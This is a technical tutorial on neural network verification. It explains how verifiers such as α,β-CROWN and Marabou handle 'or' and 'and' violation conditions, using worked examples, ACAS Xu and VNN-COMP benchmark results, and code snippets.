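In ordinary robustness, a violation occurs if any wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. The violation condition is an "or" of single atoms, with one row per wrong label, so the verifier has to refute every row. The smallest lower bound decides the outcome. ACAS Xu property 5 has the same form, with four rows.

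When the violation condition is an "and", as in property 3, one refuted row is enough, so the largest lower bound decides.

A full DNF combines the two rules. The verifier must refute at least one row in every disjunct:

the minimum over disjuncts of (the maximum over the disjunct's rows of the lower bound) > 0.

If all the disjuncts share an input box, one backward pass can bound them together. Property 8 needs a six-row matrix, with two rows for each of its three disjuncts.

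Luna stores disjuncts this way, with a map from each disjunct to its rows. LeCates and Wu say that verification succeeds if any branch is satisfied. That is correct if the branches are alternative *safe* conditions, but in a competition file they are alternative *violations*, and the verifier must rule out all of them. Applying the "any" rule to violations would make the verifier accept false properties.

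### When each row fails alone

Refuting one row is enough to rule out a conjunction, but it may be impossible even when the property holds. For the query about weak right, the property requires that, at every input, clear of conflict or weak left scores no higher than weak right. If clear of conflict meets this condition only in one part of the box and weak left only in the rest, the property holds, but neither row can be refuted on the whole box.

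To rule out the conjunction, at least one row must be positive at each input, and it may be a different row at different inputs:

min over x of (max over i of rᵢ(x)) > 0.

The verifier instead finds each row's minimum and takes the best one:

max over i of (min over x of rᵢ(x)).

This second number can never be larger than the first. If one row stays above some value on the whole box, the highest row at each input does too. The reverse is false, as a network with one input and two outputs shows:

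y₁ = x + 0.1 and y₂ = −x + 0.1, for x in [−1, 1].

The violation condition is "y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ ≤ 0". The minimum of y₁ is −0.9, at x = −1, and the minimum of y₂ is −0.9, at x = 1, so neither inequality can be refuted alone. But the larger of the two outputs is |x| + 0.1, which is never below 0.1, so the correct verdict is unsat. Tighter relaxations can't help, because both outputs are linear and their bounds are already exact.

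Splitting the box at x = 0 solves the problem. On the left half, y₂ is at least 0.1, and on the right half, y₁ is at least 0.1, so a different row rules out the violation on each half.

Branch and bound always finishes in the end if the highest row stays above some margin δ > 0 and the bounds become exact as boxes shrink. At the centre of any box, some row is at least δ, and in a small enough box that row cannot fall to zero. The number of boxes may be very large, though. Take two inputs between −1 and 1, with the rows

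x₁ + x₂ + 0.1 and −x₁ − x₂ + 0.1.

The difficult points lie on the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 0. The verifier can refute the top row on a box that touches this line only if the box's lowest corner has x₁ + x₂ > −0.1. Such a box covers less than 0.1 of the line's width, measured along x₁. The same limit applies to the other row. The line spans a width of 2, so the proof needs at least 21 boxes.

The number of boxes rises steeply with the number of inputs. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, and rows ±(x₁ + … + x₅) + 0.1, the same argument applied to volumes gives more than 2.3 million boxes. With ten inputs, it gives about 8 × 10¹⁶.

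Splitting the input box may never finish if there is no margin. One of the 16 unsimplified disjuncts of property 8 was the contradiction "y₁ < y₀ and y₀ < y₁". Suppose clear of conflict scores lower in one part of the input box and weak left scores lower in another. Some box will normally contain points on both sides of the tie, however small the boxes become, and the verifier can refute neither row on that box. It can therefore run out of time on a query that a person can easily see is contradictory, which is a good reason to simplify the DNF before running the queries.

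### Combining rows with multipliers

There is a way to refute the example without splitting. If y₁ and y₂ are both at most 0, their average must be at most 0 too. But the average is

½(x + 0.1) + ½(−x + 0.1) = 0.1.

So the two atoms can't hold together anywhere in the box.

The general method gives the rows multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 that sum to 1. Any input that satisfies all the atoms makes the weighted sum Σ λᵢ rᵢ(x) at most 0. If the verifier finds multipliers for which this sum is positive on the whole box, it has ruled out the conjunction. The multipliers can't be negative because a negative one would reverse its atom's inequality. Putting all the weight on one row gives the ordinary "any row" test, so the combined test is at least as strong.

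For linear bounds, the best multipliers close the gap completely. Suppose that the backward pass has found a linear lower bound ℓᵢ(x) = aᵢ · x + bᵢ for each row. The strongest conclusion available from these bounds is the minimum over x of the largest ℓᵢ(x). This is the solution of a linear program:

minimise s, subject to s ≥ ℓᵢ(x) for every i, with x in the box.

Attaching a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint gives the Lagrangian

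s + Σ λᵢ (ℓᵢ(x) − s).

Since s can be any number, minimising over s gives −∞ unless the multipliers add up to 1. When they do, s cancels and only Σ λᵢ ℓᵢ(x) remains. The linear program has a finite solution, so strong duality applies:

min over x of (max over i of ℓᵢ(x)) = max over λ of (min over x of Σ λᵢ ℓᵢ(x)).

The minimum on the right is easy to compute on a box. Let x̂ be the centre of the box and εⱼ its half-width along input j. With a = Σ λᵢ aᵢ and b = Σ λᵢ bᵢ, the minimum is

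a · x̂ + b − Σⱼ |aⱼ| εⱼ.

In the example, a weight of λ on y₁ and 1 − λ on y₂ gives the sum (2λ − 1)x + 0.1, whose minimum is 0.1 − |2λ − 1|. This minimum is largest at λ = ½, where it equals 0.1, and any λ strictly between 0.45 and 0.55 keeps it positive, which is enough for the proof. The five-input example needs only the same average instead of more than 2.3 million boxes.

The verifier can also get a tighter bound by combining the rows before the backward pass, which avoids relaxing neurons whose effects cancel out. In the small ReLU network, suppose the violation condition is "a₁ − a₂ + 0.1 ≤ 0 and a₂ − a₁ + 0.1 ≤ 0". The separate backward passes gave the bounds x₂ − 0.9 and −x₂ − 0.9, whose average, −0.9, proves nothing. If the verifier instead averages the rows of C first, a₁ and a₂ cancel, and the result is exactly 0.1.

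A user who already knows suitable weights can add the weighted sum as an extra output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes α,β-CROWN as a general engine for bounding computation graphs, and a weighted sum is one more linear operation in such a graph.

Multipliers can't replace splitting entirely, because a network's outputs are not linear. For x in [−1, 1], take the rows

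r₁ = 0.5 − 1.5 ReLU(x) and r₂ = 0.5 − 1.5 ReLU(−x).

At least one row equals 0.5 at every input, so no input makes both atoms true. But no multipliers can prove this on the whole box, even with exact bounds. The rows are −1 and 0.5 at x = 1, and 0.5 and −1 at x = −1, so the weighted sum is positive at x = 1 only if λ is below ⅓, and at x = −1 only if λ is above ⅔. If the verifier splits the box at x = 0, it can refute r₂ on the right half and r₁ on the left.

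### Output constraints inside the network: INVPROP

The same multipliers can improve the intermediate bounds. Ordinary bound propagation computes a range for each hidden neuron over the whole input box. A verifier searching for a counterexample needs the neuron's range only on inputs that satisfy the violation condition, and this range may be much smaller.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) gives a small example with the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) and x in [−2, 2]. Suppose a violation requires y to lie between 1 and 1.02. The input box alone limits the first neuron's sum, which is x, to [−2, 2]. The output condition alone, without the link between the two neurons, limits it to at most 1.02. Combining the input box, the output condition and the network's structure limits it to [0, 0.01], because y is below 1 when x is negative and equals 2x + 1 otherwise.

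Their method, INVPROP, enforces the output condition with multipliers γᵢ ≥ 0. To find a lower bound on some quantity q(x), such as a hidden neuron's sum, it computes

max over γ ≥ 0 of (min over x in the box of q(x) + Σ γᵢ rᵢ(x)).

The added terms are zero or negative on every violating input, so the inner minimum is never larger than q at any of these inputs, and the bound is valid for all of them. Setting every γᵢ to 0 gives ordinary bound propagation. Setting q to 0 gives the test from the previous subsection, except that the multipliers no longer have to add up to 1.

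In the implementation, γ enters the backward pass at the output layer and combines the rows before the pass reaches any ReLU. INVPROP adjusts γ and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. It updates the bounds from the last hidden layer back to the inputs, then repeats the process because a tighter bound in any layer can improve the bounds in all the others. On a control problem, this repetition tightened the intermediate bounds by two orders of magnitude.

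The rows in the formula must belong to one conjunction. If the violation condition is "D₁ or D₂", some counterexamples may satisfy D₁ but not D₂, so the verifier can't apply both sets of atoms to the same bounds. It can optimise each disjunct separately, with its own multipliers and intermediate bounds, which gives the tightest results, but the disjuncts then no longer share the slowest part of the computation. Alternatively, it can keep the looser of the two bounds for each neuron, which holds for both disjuncts but may lose much of the improvement.

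Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP inside α,β-CROWN on two sets of image networks. The first set had four networks that classify handwritten digits, each tested on 50 images, for a total of 200 robustness queries. α,β-CROWN alone proved 149 of them within five minutes each, and adding INVPROP raised the number to 154. The average time fell from 5.4 to 1.0 seconds on one network but rose from 6.7 to 8.7 on another. DeepSRGR, an earlier tool that handles output constraints with a linear solver, proved 133 and averaged between 781 and 8,960 seconds, depending on the network.

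The second test used an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons. Kotha and colleagues considered this benchmark a good fit for INVPROP because the violation condition is a conjunction. They set aside the 348 of 464 queries that α,β-CROWN could prove without tightening any intermediate bounds. Of the other 116, α,β-CROWN proved 48, and INVPROP proved six more. They applied the output constraints only to the last two intermediate layers. Tightening every layer takes time that grows with the square of the network's depth, whereas the time for ordinary bound propagation grows linearly. The experiments did not include ACAS Xu.

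### Removing inputs that are already safe: Clip-and-Verify

INVPROP needs many extra passes through the network. Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, instead reuses linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. Suppose the backward pass gives r₁(x) ≥ ℓ₁(x), but the minimum of ℓ₁ on the box is negative. The atom is still false wherever ℓ₁(x) > 0, so any counterexample must lie where ℓ₁(x) ≤ 0. Most verifiers discard ℓ₁ and split the box, but Clip-and-Verify keeps ℓ₁(x) ≤ 0 as a constraint on the inputs.

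*Relaxed clipping* uses the constraint to shrink the input box. For a constraint a · x + b ≤ 0 with aᵢ > 0, it sets every other input to the value in the box that makes the constraint easiest to satisfy. It then solves for xᵢ:

xᵢ ≤ (−b − Σ over j ≠ i of (aⱼ x̂ⱼ − |aⱼ| εⱼ)) / aᵢ.

If aᵢ is negative, the same expression gives a lower limit. Each limit takes one short calculation, and together the limits define the smallest box that contains all the remaining inputs for that constraint.

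In the one-input example, the constraint from y₁ gives x ≤ −0.1, and the one from y₂ gives x ≥ 0.1. No input satisfies both, so the verifier can return unsat without splitting. Combining the constraints is valid because the violation condition is an "and". If it were "y₁ ≤ 0 or y₂ ≤ 0", x = −1 and x = 1 would both be counterexamples, and combining the constraints would wrongly remove them.

For a property of the form "f₁(x) ≥ 0 and f₂(x) ≥ 0 and …", Zhou and colleagues describe collecting one linear bound per condition and using all of them for clipping. The negation of such a property is an "or" with one disjunct per condition, so constraints can be combined only if they belong to the same disjunct.

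Relaxed clipping can miss contradictions that involve several inputs. In the five-input example, one constraint is x₁ + … + x₅ ≤ −0.1. With the other four inputs at −1, it gives x₁ ≤ 3.9, which doesn't shrink the box at all. *Complete clipping* avoids this loss by applying the constraint directly to the quantity being bounded. By Theorem 3.1 of the paper, the minimum of a · x + c over the box, subject to g · x + h ≤ 0, equals

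max over β ≥ 0 of ((a + βg) · x̂ − Σⱼ |aⱼ + βgⱼ| εⱼ + c + βh),

provided that some input in the box satisfies the constraint. There is only one unknown, β. The expression is piecewise linear in β and changes slope only where aⱼ + βgⱼ = 0 for some j. The algorithm sorts these points and finds the one where the slope turns from positive to negative, which takes about n log n steps for n inputs.

This is the multiplier method again. If we bound one row of the five-input example and use the other as the constraint, setting β = 1 cancels all five inputs and gives a lower bound of 0.2. The bounded row is therefore positive wherever the constraint holds, which rules out the conjunction.

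With several constraints, the algorithm adjusts one multiplier at a time with the others fixed. It may not reach the best combination, but every set of non-negative multipliers gives a valid bound. On a difficult ACAS Xu instance, a round of this calculation took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, with a mean error of 0.00085. The commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds, with a mean error of 0.0007.

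Clip-and-Verify also uses these calculations on hidden neurons. In a worked example from the paper, two neurons have the sums

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7,

with x₁ in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1]. The task is to prove that ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) is never negative. On the branch where z₁ ≤ 0, ordinary bounds allow z₂ to be as high as 5, and the output's lower bound is about −3.17. Relaxed clipping lowers the upper limit on z₂ to about −2.71 and raises the output bound to −2. Complete clipping lowers the limits on z₁ and z₂ to 0 and −3, which proves that both neurons output 0 and finishes the branch.

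For input splitting, Zhou and colleagues found that it helps to split a box before clipping it. Each half then inherits the constraint from the original box and can shrink separately. The row "split, then relaxed" below shows the effect of this change on ACAS Xu:

| Method | Instances proved | Total time for proved instances (seconds) | Boxes examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 138 | 280.5 | 7.15 million |
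| Relaxed clipping | 139 | 151.4 | 3.12 million |
| Split, then relaxed clipping | 139 | 150.3 | 2.56 million |
| Complete clipping | 139 | 168.6 | 1.53 million |

Complete clipping examined 79 percent fewer boxes than the version without clipping, but relaxed clipping was slightly faster because it spent less time on each box. On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of boxes but increased the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds.

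Much of the ACAS Xu gain came from two instances. Without clipping, instance 73 took 19.2 seconds and 5.5 million boxes, about three quarters of the total. Complete clipping reduced this to 3.6 seconds and 112,000 boxes. Instance 65 timed out without clipping and took 6.9 seconds with complete clipping. The simpler instances averaged about one second with or without clipping. The totals include single-atom queries as well as conjunctions, so they measure the overall benefit of clipping, not only its effect on the gap between rows.

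### How α,β-CROWN handles ACAS Xu

The α,β-CROWN project publishes a settings file for each competition benchmark. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* reproduces the ACAS Xu file from 2023 and gives the MATLAB equivalents. CAISAR, a platform that connects users to several verifiers, has a copy with comments, which labels the file as applying to all the properties. The main settings are:

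| Setting | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `input_split: enable` | True | split the input box, not neuron phases |
| `batch_size` | 1000 | bound up to 1,000 boxes in parallel |
| `bound_prop_method` | crown | use fast bounds with fixed slopes |
| `enhanced_bound_prop_method` | alpha-crown | switch to optimised slopes on harder queries |
| `loss_reduction_func` | max | combine the rows' bounds by taking the largest |
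| `share_alphas` | True | share slopes, for faster but slightly looser bounds |
| `pgd_restarts` | 10000 | try many starting points when searching for counterexamples |

The choice of `loss_reduction_func` depends on whether the rows of C are joined by "and" or "or". The verifier needs a single number to improve when it optimises its slopes, so this function combines the values across the rows. According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, the default is to add them. A sum is a poor target for a conjunction, because refuting one row is enough. Suppose two rows have lower bounds of −0.1 and −5. Raising the second to −2 improves the sum by 3 but refutes neither row, whereas raising the first by just over 0.1 finishes the proof. With `max`, the optimiser works on the row that is closest to being refuted.

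For an "or" of single atoms, the result depends on the weakest row, so `max` would be wrong if all the atoms were rows of one group. `max` works if the verifier treats each atom as its own disjunct, because the maximum of a single row is that row.

The right setting also depends on the signs of the outputs. MathWorks uses `min` because its versions of the networks multiply the scores by −1, which turns the largest lower bound into the smallest upper bound. MathWorks also rescales the inputs, the first layer and the last layer to match the competition's networks before applying the settings.

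Taking the maximum still selects one row at a time instead of combining rows. In the example with y₁ and y₂, the maximum of the two bounds is −0.9 whatever the slopes are, so α,β-CROWN with these settings would rely on splitting the box. Splitting is often practical with only five inputs. In the test without clipping, instance 73 ran at about 285,000 boxes per second. At that rate, 2.3 million boxes would take roughly eight seconds, and the 8 × 10¹⁶ boxes of the ten-input version would take almost 9,000 years.

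## Properties that cover several input regions

When a property covers several input boxes, each box needs its own queries, and the total number of queries depends on whether the same safe set applies in every box.

### Counting the queries

Suppose one safe set applies in p boxes, B₁ to Bₚ, and an output can violate it in q ways, the disjuncts D₁ to D_q. The violation condition is

(x in B₁ or … or x in Bₚ) and (D₁ or … or D_q).

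Distributing "and" over "or" pairs every box with every disjunct, which gives p × q queries.

If each of k inputs may lie in either of two ranges, the input condition expands to 2ᵏ boxes, or 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. Covering the region outside a box that limits k inputs takes only 2k boxes, because every point there lies below the lower limit or above the upper limit of at least one input. Some of these boxes overlap, which repeats a little work but is otherwise harmless. A gap between boxes is more serious because the verifier never checks the inputs in it.

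Other properties have a separate rule for each region. Three rules for one ACAS Xu network might be:

- If the intruder is straight ahead, never advise clear of conflict (one disjunct).
- If the intruder is close and on the left, advise strong right (four disjuncts).
- If the intruder is far away, advise clear of conflict or weak left (three disjuncts).

A violation breaks one of these rules inside that rule's own region, so splitting produces one query per disjunct, for a total of 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. In general, p rules with q₁, q₂, …, qₚ disjuncts produce q₁ + q₂ + … + qₚ queries, which equals p × q when every rule has q disjuncts.

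Both kinds of property fit into one competition file, since Ladner and colleagues allow an "or" of conjunctions in the input condition as well as the output condition. The user has to keep each region together with its rule, however. Suppose the output must lie between 40 and 45 for inputs from 100 to 110, and between 80 and 85 for inputs from 200 to 210. The violation condition is

```
(assert (or
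  (and (>= X[0] 100.0) (<= X[0] 110.0)
       (or (< Y[0] 40.0) (> Y[0] 45.0)))
  (and (>= X[0] 200.0) (<= X[0] 210.0)
       (or (< Y[0] 80.0) (> Y[0] 85.0)))))
```

and it gives four queries. A user might instead write one assertion that lists the two input ranges and another that lists the four forbidden output ranges. That gives eight queries and the wrong property. No number lies in both 40–45 and 80–85, so every possible output satisfies the second assertion, and the correct verdict on the file is sat even for a perfect network.

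### What the queries can share

The q disjuncts on one box share its intermediate bounds, but a verifier can't carry these bounds over to a separate box, where the hidden neurons have different ranges. The total cost is

p full passes + p × q final passes + search.

A full pass computes bounds for all the hidden neurons on one box, a final pass computes bounds for the rows of one disjunct, and the search includes any splitting that follows.

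As a rough measure, each bounded neuron or output row counts as one unit of work. For two boxes, four single-atom disjuncts and an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons, the first round takes 2 × 300 + 8 = 608 units with sharing. Without sharing, each of the eight queries bounds the whole network again, which takes 8 × 301 = 2,408 units. When the final passes take little computation, sharing divides the work in the first round by almost q.

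A user who writes eight files and runs the verifier separately on each loses this saving and also waits for eight startups. In the 2026 competition, startup overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, and was 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN. Starting α,β-CROWN eight times therefore takes about 45 seconds, far longer than most ACAS Xu proofs.

Separate boxes still share the network's weights, so a graphics processor can apply the same operations to many boxes in parallel. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes this way. Batching shortens the running time, but the processor still does the arithmetic for every box.

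The search is harder to share between disjuncts. Two disjuncts on the same box may need splits along different inputs, and one may be finished long before the other. α,β-CROWN lists each disjunct of the violation as a separate entry in its list of undecided boxes. One difficult pair of box and disjunct can take longer than all the others combined, so p × q predicts running time poorly when the property needs many splits.

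### The shortcut of one enclosing box

A tempting way to save queries is to replace all the boxes with the smallest single box that contains them. Take a network with one input and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

which equals |x|. The property requires y ≥ 0.5 for x in [−1, −0.7] and for x in [0.7, 1]. On each of these boxes, both neurons are stable, so the bounds are exact. The minimum of y is 0.7, and both queries are unsat.

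The enclosing box is [−1, 1], which has length 2.0, while the two original boxes have a total length of 0.6. At x = 0, y is 0, so the verifier returns sat. But x = 0 lies in the gap between the two boxes, where the property does not apply, so this counterexample is spurious.

An unsat verdict on the enclosing box proves the property, because the box contains every input the property covers. A sat verdict disproves it only if the counterexample lies in one of the original boxes. If the counterexample lies outside them, the result is inconclusive and the user still has to run the separate queries.

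The gap usually gets worse with more inputs. If one box has the range [−1, −0.7] in all five inputs and the other has the range [0.7, 1], together they fill only 0.015 percent of the enclosing box. The shortcut is also of little use when the regions have different rules, because the network would have to satisfy all the rules everywhere in the enclosing box. No network could do that in the example with the output ranges 40–45 and 80–85.

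A compromise is to compute the intermediate bounds on the enclosing box and run the final passes on the original boxes. This needs one full pass instead of p, and it is sound because a range that holds on [−1, 1] also holds on any part of it. It can't produce a counterexample in the gap, but the bounds are looser. In the example, both neurons appear unstable. With a slope of ½ for both lower lines, the bound is y ≥ ½x − ½x = 0, which is too weak. With slopes of 1 and 0, it becomes y ≥ x, which is at least 0.7 on the right-hand box, and the opposite slopes work on the left. A verifier that optimises its slopes separately for each box can therefore recover this proof. In deeper networks, the wider ranges also loosen the upper lines, and no choice of lower slope can tighten them.

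### ACAS Xu property 6

Property 6 requires one of the networks to advise clear of conflict when the intruder is at least 12,000 feet away and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction to the ownship. The angle to the intruder must lie between 0.7 and 3.141592 radians, or between −3.141592 and −0.7. In VNN-LIB, before any rescaling, this part of the input condition reads

```
(assert (or (and (>= X[1] 0.7) (<= X[1] 3.141592))
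            (and (>= X[1] -3.141592) (<= X[1] -0.7))))
```

With four disjuncts for each box, p × q is 8.

The two ranges cover every direction except those within 40 degrees of straight ahead. In the air, the covered directions form one connected region, since π and −π both mean "directly behind". The region becomes two boxes only because the network's angle input jumps from one end of its scale to the other there.

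A single box enclosing both regions would also include the wedge between them. An intruder in that wedge flying the opposite way may be on a nearly head-on course, so a turn could be the right advice. In that case, the verifier would report correct behaviour as a violation.

Reluplex proved property 6 in 180,288 seconds, or about 50 hours, with 548,496 case splits. This was the longest time Katz and colleagues reported for any property proved on a single network. Property 10, which also requires the output "clear of conflict" but has a single input box, took 19,944 seconds. The two properties use different networks and regions, so the "or" may explain only part of the difference. In 2026, at least three verifiers settled property 6 within the competition's time limit.

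### Learned database indexes

The nn4sys benchmark contains properties with many more regions. It includes learned indexes, which are networks that predict where a database stores the record for a given key. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) explain in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* that the network's output can be arbitrary for a key that isn't in the database. Testing all the stored keys can't rule this out, so the specification has to cover the ranges between them.

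Each specification is a collection of pairs, each with an input interval and an output interval. Every key in the input interval must receive a position in the output interval. A position can be too low or too high, so each pair has two disjuncts, and N pairs give 2N queries on N boxes. A file with 1,000 pairs would need 1,000 full passes and 2,000 final passes, although one backward pass can compute the upper and lower limits on the position together. Each query is small because a key is a single number. Most of the work comes from the number of boxes, so this kind of property is well suited to batching.

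The original learned index also contained a case distinction, because a first network chose which of several second-stage networks made the prediction. Verifiers could not easily handle this switch. For the 2021 benchmark, the developers merged the two stages by adding hand-crafted layers. The current version uses one larger network instead.

The 2026 benchmark has 194 instances on eleven networks. Two of the networks are learned indexes, four estimate how many records a database query will return, and five choose the bitrate for streaming video. The leading results were:

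| Verifier | Instances proved, out of 194 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 194 |
| Vibecheck | 184 |
| PyRAT | 163 |
| NeuralSAT | 121 |
| n2v | 37 |

No instance had a counterexample. The totals combine all three applications, so a low score could reflect trouble with the more complicated networks rather than the number of regions. The totals also exclude Marabou, which did not take part in 2026, although *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) records that it entered nn4sys two years earlier. The latest results therefore can't show whether a solver that handles the whole disjunction in one query would do better on these files.

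### Regions defined by a function: Lyapunov certificates

In control engineering, a function of the state often defines the input region, so the region has no fixed limits. Suppose a network steers a pendulum or a drone towards a goal state. To prove that it succeeds, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which, much like an energy, assigns zero to the goal and a positive number to every other state. If V shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at every time step, the system approaches the goal.

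This decrease normally holds only near the goal, in a sublevel set: the states with V(x) < ρ for some threshold ρ. When V is a network, the sublevel set can have almost any shape, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions. Earlier methods checked the decrease on a whole box B and then took the largest sublevel set that fitted inside it. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) show in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* that this condition is stricter than necessary. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, a simple gradient search always found states in the box where V failed to decrease, so the older condition could not be proved.

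Their solution turns the sublevel set into part of an "or". Let x′ be the state one time step after x. For every x in B, they require

V(x) ≥ ρ, or (V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ is in B).

In other words, either the state is outside the sublevel set, or V decreases and the next state stays in B. The next state must stay in B because V might also be small outside it, where the verifier has checked nothing. If the condition holds, a system that starts in B with V(x) < ρ is still in B with V(x′) < ρ after one step. The same argument applies to every later step.

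The older methods could also miss part of the region from which the system converges, even when their condition held. Yang and colleagues give an example with two state variables in which x′ = 0.9x, V(x) = x₁² + x₂² and B is the square [−1, 1]². The system converges from everywhere in the square, which has an area of 4, but the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside is a disc with an area of about 3.14. The new condition can certify the whole square because it allows a sublevel set to extend past the edge of B.

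#### Counting the disjuncts

A violation needs V(x) < ρ together with at least one failure. Either V does not decrease enough, or one of the n state variables in x′ falls below its lower limit or rises above its upper limit. This gives 2n + 1 disjuncts, each with two atoms:

- V(x) < ρ and V(x′) > (1 − κ)V(x)
- V(x) < ρ and x′ᵢ < lower limit i, for i = 1, …, n
- V(x) < ρ and x′ᵢ > upper limit i, for i = 1, …, n

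All of them apply to the same box, so in the cost formula p is 1 and q is 2n + 1.

The table lists these counts beside the times that Yang and colleagues report for their own controllers. Some controllers receive only part of the state and estimate the rest, and their estimation errors count as additional state variables.

| System | State variables | Disjuncts | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
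| Pendulum | 2 | 5 | 33 seconds |
| Pendulum, only the angle visible | 4 | 9 | 94 seconds |
| Drone | 6 | 13 | 1.1 hours |
| Drone with a lidar sensor | 8 | 17 | 8.9 hours |

From the first row to the last, the number of disjuncts rises by a factor of 3.4 and the time by a factor of almost 1,000. The extra disjuncts alone can't explain the increase in time. The networks also differ, and each additional state variable adds another input to split.

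#### How α,β-CROWN proves the condition

The user builds a single computation graph of the controller, the system's dynamics and V that outputs every quantity in the condition. α,β-CROWN then rewrites the property as an "and" of clauses, as Li and colleagues describe. One clause is "V(x) ≥ ρ or V decreases enough", and each limit on x′ gives another. Each clause rules out one disjunct of the violation. The verifier bounds the alternatives in a clause together, and proving any one of them on a box proves the clause on that box.

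On a small box outside the sublevel set, the bound on V is enough to prove all 2n + 1 clauses. Well inside the set, the verifier has to prove the decrease and all the limits on x′. Boxes that cross the boundary V(x) = ρ can be slow to verify, because V is below ρ in one part of the box and above it in another. If V also decreases a little way beyond the boundary, the decrease is enough to prove the decrease clause across the whole box. Otherwise, the verifier has to keep splitting the box.

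Yang and colleagues use bisection to find the largest threshold ρ that works. They try a value, then raise or lower it depending on the result. Each trial requires verifying the whole condition again.

The goal state causes a different difficulty because V is zero there both before and after the step. The decrease condition therefore holds with no margin, and splitting might never finish. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour cuts through the goal. In a simplified example, Li and colleagues allow a tolerance of one millionth.

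The new condition and verifier were also faster on larger systems. Yang and colleagues used them to verify controllers produced by an earlier method, DITL, and compared the running times with those of DITL's own verifier, which uses mixed-integer programming. The time fell from 448 to 129 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart and from 1,935 to 217 seconds for a model aircraft with six state variables. On the pendulum, α,β-CROWN was slower, at 11.3 seconds against 7.8, mostly because of its startup time. Both the condition and the solver differed in these comparisons, so they don't isolate the benefit of the "or".

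They did reveal that DITL's code for the aircraft had skipped some regions of the box. DITL's verification failed once the code included them.

#### Continuous time and related certificates

If time is continuous, there is no next state to test. Li and colleagues use two conditions instead. The first concerns the ring between two levels of V, c₁ and c₂, where V must decrease fast enough. Its violation is a single conjunction:

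c₁ ≤ V(x) and V(x) ≤ c₂ and V does not decrease fast enough.

The lower level c₁ removes a small neighbourhood of the goal, and with it the problem of the missing margin.

The second condition prevents the system from leaving B. On the edge of the box, wherever V(x) ≤ c₂, the direction of motion must not point outwards. A box with n state variables has 2n faces, and each face is itself a box with one variable fixed. Checking them one by one takes 2n queries, so the total is again 2n + 1. The amount of computation differs, though, because in discrete time the disjuncts share one input box and its intermediate bounds, while here each face needs its own full pass.

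The constraint "in the box" adds no disjuncts when it is part of a property's assumption. Li and colleagues also treat contraction, the property that nearby states move closer together over time. Their condition is that if two neighbouring states both lie in the box and in the sublevel set, then the distance between them shrinks. Negating this condition leaves the assumption unchanged, so the box's limits become extra atoms in one conjunction and the violation has a single disjunct.

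VNN-COMP tests Lyapunov conditions in its LSNC-ReLU benchmark, which models a drone with six state variables and uses random rings of the form c₁ < V(x) < c₂. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. No other verifier proved any instance, though NNV found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT found eight.

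## Giving the whole disjunction to Marabou

Marabou, an open-source SMT-style verifier, can keep the "or" in the query and choose between the alternatives during the search, whereas splitting removes it before the search begins. As Daggitt and colleagues explain, Marabou represents a network as variables and constraints between them. It can therefore treat an "or" over the outputs as another constraint with several cases, like a ReLU.

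### An "or" in the Python interface

A user adds the constraint with `addDisjunctionConstraint`. According to Marabou's reference page, this method takes a list of lists of equations, where each inner list is one disjunct. The input is therefore in DNF, an "or" of disjuncts that are each an "and" of equations.

Marabou's *Disjunction Constraint Example* loads a network that reads handwritten digits and requires every input pixel to be exactly 0 or exactly 1. For each pixel `var`, it builds the equations `var = 0` and `var = 1`, called `eq1` and `eq2`, and then runs

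```
net1.addDisjunctionConstraint([[eq1], [eq2]])
net1.setLowerBound(var, 0)
net1.setUpperBound(var, 1)
```

The network's input has 784 pixels, so Marabou receives 784 constraints with two alternatives each. Expanding them into a DNF would give 2⁷⁸⁴ disjuncts, or about 10²³⁶, too many for any tool to write down. The example puts no condition on the outputs, so any black-and-white image satisfies the query. It therefore demonstrates the syntax but doesn't show how fast the solver is on a hard property.

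Isac (2026) calls this Python documentation outdated in a July tutorial, *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, so users should check the method names against their installed version.

### From ReLU and Max to general disjunctions

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, which had no general way to state such a constraint, so the ACAS Xu properties each came with custom code. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) report in *Marabou 2.0* that Marabou initially supported only two non-linear constraints, ReLU and Max. Version 2.0 supports more than ten, including absolute value, rounding and the disjunction, which they list as "DNF".

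Wu and colleagues divide these constraints into two groups. Piecewise-linear constraints, such as ReLU, Max and the disjunction, become linear once the solver has picked a case. The other group includes smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which no finite list of linear cases describes exactly. In the code, every piecewise-linear constraint implements the same interface, so the search can treat a disjunction much like a ReLU that may have more than two cases.

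### Two safe advisories as two constraints

The violation condition of ACAS Xu property 8, which allows clear of conflict (y₀) or weak left (y₁), is an "and" of two four-way "or"s. Marabou can take both as they are, without the expansion into 16 disjuncts:

```
net = Marabou.read_onnx("acas.onnx")
y = net.outputVars[0].flatten()

def at_most(a, b):      # the atom y[a] <= y[b]
    eq = MarabouCore.Equation(MarabouCore.Equation.LE)
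    eq.addAddend(1, y[a])
    eq.addAddend(-1, y[b])
    eq.setScalar(0)
    return eq

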